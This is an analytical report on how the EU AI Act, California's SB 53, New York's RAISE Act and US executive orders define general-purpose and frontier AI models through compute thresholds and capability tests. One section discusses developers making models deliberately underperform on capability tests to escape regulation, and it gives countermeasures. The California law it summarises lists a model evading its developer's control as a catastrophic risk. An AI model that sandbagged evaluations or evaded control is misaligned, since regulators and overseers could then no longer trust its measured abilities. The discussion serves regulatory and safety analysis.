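The compute count for this threshold is *cumulative*, so it includes more than the main training run. If a developer generates 100 practice examples with an AI model and keeps the best 10 for training, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. Compute for evaluations and red-teaming does not count, so extra testing can't push a model over the threshold. In *distillation*, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing "parent" model. The compute used to train the parent does not count either,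 so a distilled model may be more capable than one would expect from its compute count.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It often has to do this before training ends, because developers plan their compute in advance and can usually predict the total.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the class, for example by giving actual or forecast benchmark results well below those of the leading models. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission considers those part of managing the risk. A content filter on a highly capable model, for example, would not take the model out of the class.

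### What providers have to test

The EU requires little testing of a model just because it is general-purpose. According to the European Commission, the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their systems, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The documentation must describe the testing process and the results of any evaluation, but the Commission's list of duties does not include red-teaming or testing for dangerous capabilities.

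Open-source providers can be exempt from the documentation duties if they let people freely use, modify and share a model and do not make money from it. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including documented adversarial testing,
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level,
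- track and report serious incidents, and
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattack.

The European Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, not just once before release. It considers the lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities. Providers should do more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions. They can show that they comply with these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with more detailed measures, or by other adequate means. The Commission also acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing their methods, which may be inconsistent at first.

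Training compute therefore makes a large difference to how much testing the law requires, but mostly at the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A broad chatbot model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has mainly documentation duties, unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

### Narrow systems with high-risk purposes

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI *systems*, which can require more of a narrow product than the Act requires of an ordinary general-purpose model. These rules cover uses the Act lists as high-risk and certain AI in regulated products. The classification does not depend on how broad a system's capabilities are. A program that only ranks CVs can be high-risk because of the use its provider intends.

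Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on data, documentation, cybersecurity and other matters. If the system is based on a general-purpose model, the rules for high-risk systems and those for general-purpose models can both apply. For example, the model's provider has duties for the model, and a company selling a recruitment tool built on it has duties for the tool.

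The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this part of the Act to make the rules simpler to apply. It postpones the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Council of the European Union, 2026). The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. So in December 2026 the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply, but its main testing requirements for high-risk narrow systems do not. Older product laws, such as the one on medical devices, still apply.

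The same regulation gives intended purpose more weight in deciding which product components are high-risk. *Safety components* now include those whose intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only add convenience or improve performance do not qualify. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, regardless of how the provider describes its purpose.

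One of the new bans depends on a system's capabilities as well as its purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited providers from selling AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Council of the European Union's text also covers systems made for other purposes if their design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. This applies equally to a narrow photo editor and a chatbot. EU law can therefore regulate a particular harmful capability without first establishing how broad the system is, although this ban covers only a specific kind of content.

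### Modifying someone else's model

A company that fine-tunes another developer's general-purpose model could in principle become the provider of a new one. The European Commission wants this to happen only if the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

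The formula shows how much training that is. Suppose the company keeps the number of parameters the same and continues ordinary training. Then 6 and *P* are the same for both runs, and the ratio depends only on the tokens:

(6 × *P* × *D*ₘ) / (6 × *P* × *D*ₒ) = *D*ₘ / *D*ₒ

*D*ₘ is the number of tokens used in the modification, and *D*ₒ is the number used in the original training. If the developer trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, the company would need to use more than 4 trillion to modify it. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes a model on its own records would use far fewer.

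If the company does not know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. For the largest models, this substitute can be far stricter than the normal rule, so a company could face a lower cutoff because the original developer kept its compute secret. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the normal cutoff would be 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times the substitute.

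Companies above the threshold have duties only for their modification, so they can add to the existing documentation without rewriting all of it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. But if the original provider trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

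The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. The criterion keeps most small companies free of duties they could hardly fulfil. But the compute used for further training is an imperfect measure of how much the model changed, which is the Commission's underlying concern. A small amount of training on carefully chosen material could change a model more than a large amount on text similar to what it had already seen.

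### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require providers to reduce risks or recall a model from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

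The 2026 regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It did not amend Article 3(63), the 10²⁵ threshold or the duties of general-purpose model providers, but it changed who supervises some products that contain these models. Under the Council of the European Union's text, the AI Office alone now supervises an AI system when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the system and the general-purpose model in it. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and systems that police forces provide. For a company such as OpenAI, this generally puts the model and the chatbot under one supervisor, while a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model would normally answer to a national authority.

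## Measuring breadth by testing the model

The European Commission based its rule of thumb on training compute partly because it could not feasibly list the tasks that make a model general-purpose. Another option is to test what a model can do and work out its breadth from the results. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* is the conference version. The study does not express the Commission's position, and it leaves the choice of a pass mark to the authorities.

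### The four steps

Burden and colleagues wanted a test that follows Article 3(63), gives a clear answer, is hard to manipulate and stays relevant for about two years. It works as follows:

1. Decide exactly what to test, including any tools the model may use.
2. Exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks.
3. Test the model in four cognitive domains and give it a score in each.
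4. Combine the scores into a single measure of generality.

The first step matters because a model with a calculator or web search can do things it can't do alone. Even the way a tester connects to the model can change the result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between requests. Burden and colleagues therefore want testers to fix the tools and settings in advance and use the same ones for every model.

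In the second step, the instructions can be text, speech or a few worked examples. A chess program, a weather model or a transcriber that can only write down what it hears would not go past this step. A transcriber built from a language model might follow other instructions, and if it does, the tester would have to go on to the third step.

The four domains come from a list of 14 abilities, which other researchers derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. This theory arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. Burden and colleagues chose:

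- **attention and search:** finding the relevant information in a stream of data,
- **comprehension and expression:** understanding and producing language or other meaningful content,
- **conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples or instructions, and
- **quantitative and logical reasoning.**

They left out abilities such as planning, navigation and social interaction, mainly to reduce the work for developers. They regard the four they chose as a minimum and accept that other selections could be defended.

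Testing abilities avoids part of the task-counting problem. For example, checking identities for a border force requires the same abilities as checking them for a bank, so the second task adds nothing to the score. However, someone still has to choose the domains.

### How ADeLe rates a question

For the third step, Burden and colleagues recommend ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 16,108 test questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues took the questions from 20 existing benchmarks and rated what each question demands of whoever answers it (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025).

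Every question has a rating on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to "5+" for the highest. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. One of these two is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. The other is how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, ten easy additions in one exercise require no more arithmetic skill than one, but they give ten chances to make a mistake.

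For example, a puzzle about what follows from "all A are B, some B are C" might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. This task might be at level 4 for understanding other people's minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

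Rating every question by hand would have been very expensive, so Zhou and colleagues gave written descriptions of the levels to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which produced all 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. Their agreed levels correlated well with GPT-4o's, at 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales and 0.86 on average, though this doesn't prove that either set of ratings is right.

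### From answers to a capability profile

A *capability profile* is a set of scores, one for each ability, showing how hard a task the model can handle in each. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the scoring with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, and the scale for knowledge of natural science. They kept only the questions where no other demand had a higher rating than natural science, which left 3,785. They then worked out how often the model was right at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

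*P*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

*P*(*d*) is the chance of success at level *d*, *k* is how steeply the curve falls, and *a* is the ability score. When *d* equals *a*, the chance of success is one half. Llama's ability score was 4.3, so it would get about half the questions right at level 4.3 and more at lower levels.

This score depends much less on the mix of questions than an ordinary percentage does. Llama got 62% of the selected questions right. If a tester included each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3. So a developer can't raise the score just by choosing a benchmark with more easy questions.

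A tester can also compare a model's profile with the demands of a new task. If a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and the task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second score is too low. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses these ratings to predict risk from a prompt before the model answers.

It is still unclear what counts as "competent". Burden and colleagues want to define each level by the share of people who could solve its questions, about one in ten at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3. Confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a question would take about 100,000 participants, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. They also note that the results depend heavily on the participants' education and expertise.

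The published scores use the original scale, which does not seem to match the proposed human scale. On the human scale, only one person in 10,000 could solve a level 4 question, yet most schoolchildren can solve the Sally-Anne task. Until someone does the calibration, it is unclear what level of human competence a pass mark of 4 represents.

### Averaging an uneven profile

Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 in the four domains. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average:

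- **Arithmetic mean:** (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4.0
- **Geometric mean:** (5 × 5 × 5 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 3.3
- **Harmonic mean:** 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.5

A model that scored 4 in every domain would get 4.0 on all three. With a cut-off of 4.0, the uneven model counts as general only under the arithmetic mean, where strengths can make up for the weakness. Another method sets a pass mark for each domain and counts the passes. The uneven model would count as general if it needed three passes out of four, but not if it needed all four.

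Burden and colleagues suggest the geometric or harmonic mean for regulators who want to be more cautious about classing a model as general-purpose. Being more cautious about imposing duties could mean being less cautious about safety, because being bad at arithmetic does not make a model's other abilities less dangerous. For deciding how much to test, the arithmetic mean or a three-out-of-four rule seems more sensible, since a model with three strong domains can still do many things.

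### What a cut-off of 4.0 does to real models

Burden and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models, using the ADeLe results from Zhou and colleagues. The models are now old, so their scores illustrate the method but are weak evidence about today's systems. The table gives the scores for six of the models. DeepSeek's R1, a larger model, is the parent of the two distilled Qwen models.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | General at 4.0? |
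|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | No |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | No |

The choice of average hardly matters here because each model scores fairly evenly across the four domains. The cut-off matters much more. With the arithmetic mean, eight of the 15 models pass at a cut-off of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

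Burden and colleagues write that a cut-off of 4.0 appears to capture the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But in their own table, every average for GPT-4o is below 4.0. A cut-off of 3.75 would include GPT-4o but still exclude the largest Llama model, which it would be odd to call narrow, since it can hold a conversation, write code and translate.

The European Commission's compute criterion gives a different result. Under the formula *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, a model with 405 billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 41 billion training tokens. A model with 14 billion parameters needs about 1.2 trillion, including the training of the Qwen model it started from. Developers of the Commission's reference models often used trillions of tokens, so both models are very probably above the line. Both also generate text, so the criterion indicates that both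 are general-purpose. (Burden and colleagues give neither a size nor a token count for GPT-4o.)

The ability test ranks the smaller Qwen model above the larger Llama model, but the compute rule puts the Llama model much closer to the heaviest duties, which apply at the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Llama model would reach that threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens, while the Qwen model would need about 119 trillion.

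Burden and colleagues also plot ability against training compute, on an axis labelled from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Those labels look too low, since the largest Llama model would pass 10²² FLOP after training on about 4 billion tokens.

Distillation from R1 probably explains part of the small model's high score, but the choice of domains may explain more. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while training it to reason step by step improves logic and abstraction. The framework uses two domains for logic and abstraction and none of ADeLe's five knowledge scales. This favors a small model that reasons well over a large one that knows more, although knowledge of medicine, law and chemistry surely widens the range of tasks a model can do.

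The authorities would also have to decide whether to raise the cut-off as models improve. Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating it periodically. That makes sense for systemic risk, which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, but the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) includes no such comparison. If the cut-off rose, a model could stop being classed as general-purpose without losing any abilities.

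### Generality as consistency

José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on both the framework and ADeLe, had earlier proposed a formal measure that separates generality from capability. It also starts from a curve, *ψ*(*h*), which gives the share of tasks a system solves at each difficulty *h*. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

The next step is to calculate the spread, *S*:

*S* = √(2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)

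Generality is 1/*S*. The spread *S* is small if the system solves almost everything up to a certain difficulty and almost nothing beyond it. It is large if the system solves some hard tasks but fails some easy ones, as a specialist would.

For example, a test might contain tasks with difficulties from 0 to 4, half about language and half about images. System A solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder. System B solves every language task and no image tasks, so it solves half the tasks at each difficulty. Both have a capability of 2. A's spread is √(4 − 4) = 0, so its generality is infinite. B's spread is √(8 − 4) = 2, so its generality is 0.5.

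This measure shows that a system can be capable without being general, and nobody has to divide the tasks into domains to use it. But the result depends on the set of tasks. If the tester removed the image tasks, B would solve everything in the set and its generality would be unlimited too. A weak system that can do only the easiest tasks in every field would also count as perfectly general. A regulator would therefore need to look at both numbers, much as Article 3(63) requires both generality and competence.

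### Comparison with an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same theory of human intelligence for a more ambitious purpose, to test whether an AI system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points, and counts a system that scores 100% as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
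|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These are still the latest published scores. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues listed only these two models on the definition's website, although OpenAI had much stronger ones by then.

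The definition specifies what to test but has no fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best material available at the time. That makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two testers may give the same system different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that using domains psychologists had already settled is an advantage, because nobody can quietly drop one after a system does badly in it. The paper also distinguishes breadth, which here means covering many domains, from coping with new conditions.

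The choice of average matters far more for these profiles than for those in the European study. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals, using 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%. GPT-5's score fell to 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean, while GPT-4's was 0% with both. The 16% is partly an artefact, because a geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5's is above zero only because Fourati replaced its zero for memory storage with a very small positive number.

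Fourati thinks a system that fails completely in one essential domain is not generally intelligent. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, likewise doubts that a high score for speed should make up for an inability to retain new information. These are good objections to a definition of human-like intelligence, but they matter less for deciding how much to test. A chatbot that remembers nothing from one day to the next can still write code and answer chemistry questions. GPT-4 scored only 27%, but it is hard to call it narrow.

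### Whether a set of tests can represent everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and a room for things found on a wall, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

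Raji and colleagues argue that every set of test questions is finite and that particular people chose it for particular reasons. The creators of GLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding, started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. They narrowed these to about nine tasks, all of them in English, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. In ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful for specific tasks. To study broader abilities, they recommend other methods, such as audits, adversarial testing and close analysis of a system's errors.

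ADeLe addresses part of this criticism. Raji and colleagues object that benchmark creators collect convenient tasks without a theory of the abilities behind them. Zhou and colleagues start with such a theory and use it to check what each benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks also test abilities their creators did not intend, or lack questions at some levels of difficulty. But ADeLe takes its questions from those same benchmarks. Most of the questions require no social or spatial reasoning, and the first version contains only text.

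A regulator also needs to know less than Raji and colleagues have in mind, because Article 3(63) requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks, which is far less than every task. A high score on a varied sample of tasks is therefore good evidence that a model is broad although, as with tests of adaptability, a low score doesn't prove that it is narrow.

How much a tester can learn from a sample also depends on whether abilities are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models. On five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. On a set of four benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards,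 when models trained to reason step by step appeared.

The last group contained only four models, so the fall may not mean much. Krakauer also points out that later models tend to be better at everything, which inflates the correlations. But if abilities really are becoming less correlated, testers will have to measure more of them directly.

### Domains based on human thought

Another objection is that the domains describe human minds, and an AI system's abilities may divide up differently. The two approaches differ in which human abilities they include. Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory and speed each a tenth of the total, while Zhou and colleagues consider such concepts not very informative for AI. Burden and colleagues say they use the human theory mainly as inspiration, and acknowledge critics who think it neglects creativity and practical problem-solving.

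The human model probably does little harm when the system is a chatbot, because people use chatbots for work that people do. It is less suitable for systems that work with proteins or weather data. The framework would exclude most such systems at the second step, before anyone measured what they can do.

### Abilities outside the battery

None of the four domains is a dangerous capability. A tester can't infer from a high logical reasoning score whether a model can find a flaw in a particular piece of software, and would still need to test that directly even if the model had a broad profile.

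The profiles may help testers decide where to look, because testers can rate a new task on the same scales and predict whether the model will succeed. Burden and colleagues report that these predictions regularly reach an AUROC of 0.85 or more. A score of 0.85 means that, given one task the model solved and one it failed, the method gives the solved task the higher chance of success 85% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that their method also beat the alternatives on unfamiliar benchmarks. But testers can only rate a dangerous task if someone has thought of it.

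The 50% mark is also a poor guide to danger. Raji and colleagues cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. With misuse, by contrast, even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds at a harmful task 10% of the time, its ability score is below the level of that task, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

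### Developers who want a low score

Any pass mark gives some developers a reason to make their models underperform. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model, for example, would need to lose only 0.14 of a level on average to fall below 4.0. A developer could train a model to answer some test questions badly, or choose settings that make it look weaker. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that developers might exploit small differences near a threshold. They recommend fixed settings, controlled test environments, restricted access to the questions and rewording some of them. They also recommend updating the questions regularly, mainly because models may have seen the old ones in training and would then score too high.

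Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in a companion study on identifying the most advanced models for the systemic-risk rules. They propose a weighted combination of benchmark scores, with a threshold based on a reference model. They also recommend taking measures against deliberate underperformance, having a group of experts from several disciplines oversee the choice of benchmarks, and having the authorities update the method every six months.

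Compute is harder to fake in this way, since making the model give wrong answers doesn't change how much the developer used. But a regulator that relies only on compute would miss the difference between the distilled Qwen model and a weaker model of the same size. The regulator could instead use compute to decide which models to test, then run the tests itself under conditions the developer does not control.

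## United States rules: breadth with compute, or one dangerous ability

Lawmakers and officials in the United States use two different triggers for AI rules. Laws in California and New York cover models that are both broad and very large, much as the EU does for systemic risk. The federal government has instead started testing models for one dangerous capability, hacking, under an order that mentions neither breadth nor training compute.

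### California's definition of a frontier model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that meets all three of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on "a broad data set",
- it is "designed for generality of output", and
- it is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

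A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At about six operations per parameter per training token, a dense model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

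The duties apply to *frontier developers*, defined as those who have themselves used that much compute or intend to. A company like Latitude, which built AI Dungeon on another company's model, would therefore have no duties under SB 53, no matter how many things players could do with the game.

A system falls outside the law if it fails any one of the three conditions. The verdicts below are inferences from the law's wording and do not take compute into account.

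| Narrow system | Is it a foundation model under SB 53? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program trained on games | No | It fails all three conditions |
| Weather model | No | "Generality of output", because it only produces forecasts |
| Transcriber trained from scratch | No | "Generality of output", even if the recordings cover every subject |
| Model trained on DNA or protein sequences | Probably not | "Generality of output", although it may adapt to many tasks within biology |
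| Hacking model trained only on code and software flaws | Probably not | "A broad data set", and perhaps "designed for generality of output" |
| Hacking model fine-tuned from a chatbot's model | Unclear | The original training data was broad, but the developer may say that it designed the new model for one job |

The last row is difficult because the word "designed" makes the developer's intentions relevant. The test in the EU's Article 3(63) is whether a model "displays" generality, which a tester can settle by trying the model. In California, a developer could at least argue that a model's unexpected abilities were not part of its design. That argument would be weak for a model that plainly does many things, but the law has no list of tasks or pass mark that would rule it out.

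For now, the compute condition probably excludes nearly all narrow systems, so these words matter mainly for very large specialised models. They exclude the harmless climate models that worried Wang and colleagues, but they would also exclude an equally large model specialised in something dangerous.

### What developers must publish before release

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers fairly basic information, such as the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.

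*Large* frontier developers, whose annual revenue (including affiliated companies) is more than $500 million, must also write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they use those assessments when deciding whether to deploy it. Their transparency reports must also summarise the assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe any particular test, and developers do not need the state's approval to release a model.

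California defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The state therefore uses breadth and compute to decide which models need an assessment, and this list of dangers to decide what the assessment covers.

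*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why a state might choose such light duties. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose it, and giving public bodies the power to check their claims. This is a reasonable argument for a trigger based on breadth, because if nobody knows which capability will cause trouble next, it makes sense to collect information about the models that can do the most things.

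California's rules are weak on checking, and Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also treat which companies to cover as an open question of implementation. A July 2026 House bill, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further by having licensed outside organisations assess the frameworks of "very large" frontier developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

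### New York's RAISE Act

Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a different trigger. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Neither test depended on breadth, so a specialised model would have counted if it was large and expensive enough.

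Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended Act limits frontier models to foundation models, with the same three conditions and 10²⁶ threshold as California's law, so it also excludes narrow systems.

The amendments also brought the duties closer to California's. The original bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act instead requires them to publish a framework and to disclose risk assessments when they release a model. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

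Dropping the ban matters more for broad models than for narrow ones. But because the definition changed, neither state has a rule for large models that are narrow but dangerous, although New York's legislature had voted for one.

### The 2023 order and its lower line for biology

Executive Order 14110, an earlier federal rule, made an explicit exception for one kind of fairly narrow model. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order required companies to tell the government how they planned to train certain powerful models, how they protected those models from theft, and how the models did in red-team tests.

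The order defined "dual-use foundation models" by their breadth, size and danger. A model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or easy to modify so that it would be. The order's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and carrying out powerful cyberattacks.

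Testing every large model for all this would have taken time, so the order set temporary compute thresholds until the Department of Commerce worked out better ones. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The lower threshold implies that such a model could be dangerous at a scale where a chatbot would not be.

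The exception did not fit the definition well. DNA sequences are hardly "broad data" in the usual sense, and a biological model can pass the compute threshold while being quite small. A model with 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens would use about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, but the definition called for tens of billions of parameters. Companies could have argued about whether such a model had to be reported. Still, unlike SB 53, the order had a way to cover a known danger outside the large general models.

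### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a new order on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government and private computer systems. Section 3 deals with the release of AI models, and gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
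2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

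The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before a public release, so the government could have more than a month's warning of what the public will get.

The order leaves the key determination to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, who must consult other officials. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous because, read strictly, it has the director choose the threshold but doesn't make clear who applies it to each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as giving the director both jobs.

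Participation is voluntary, so a developer that never asks about its model breaks no rule in the order. Section 3 also bars using its provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Section 3 does not require a covered model to be broad. It refers to "AI models" throughout, without conditions on training data, number of tasks, parameters or compute, and it directs the agencies to measure only hacking ability. A specialised model that can only find and exploit software flaws could qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", so the word "frontier" has no fixed meaning that would exclude such a model, though it might lead officials to look only at the largest general models.

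This wording addresses the problem that the same abilities make a model useful for both attacking and defending computer systems. Both uses depend on how well the model finds flaws, regardless of what else it can do. For defense, the order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

However, this kind of trigger is harder to apply than a compute threshold, because a developer can calculate its own training compute but cannot run a classified benchmark. The maker of a specialised hacking tool would have to ask the government whether its tool was covered, and a small company might not think to ask.

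### The unpublished framework

The agencies appear to have met their deadline. A White House official said that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not published the framework, and it was still unpublished in mid-October.

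IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that the White House shared high-level details of its unpublished framework with a handful of technology companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for the rules of the review process, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under freedom of information law. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers in October.

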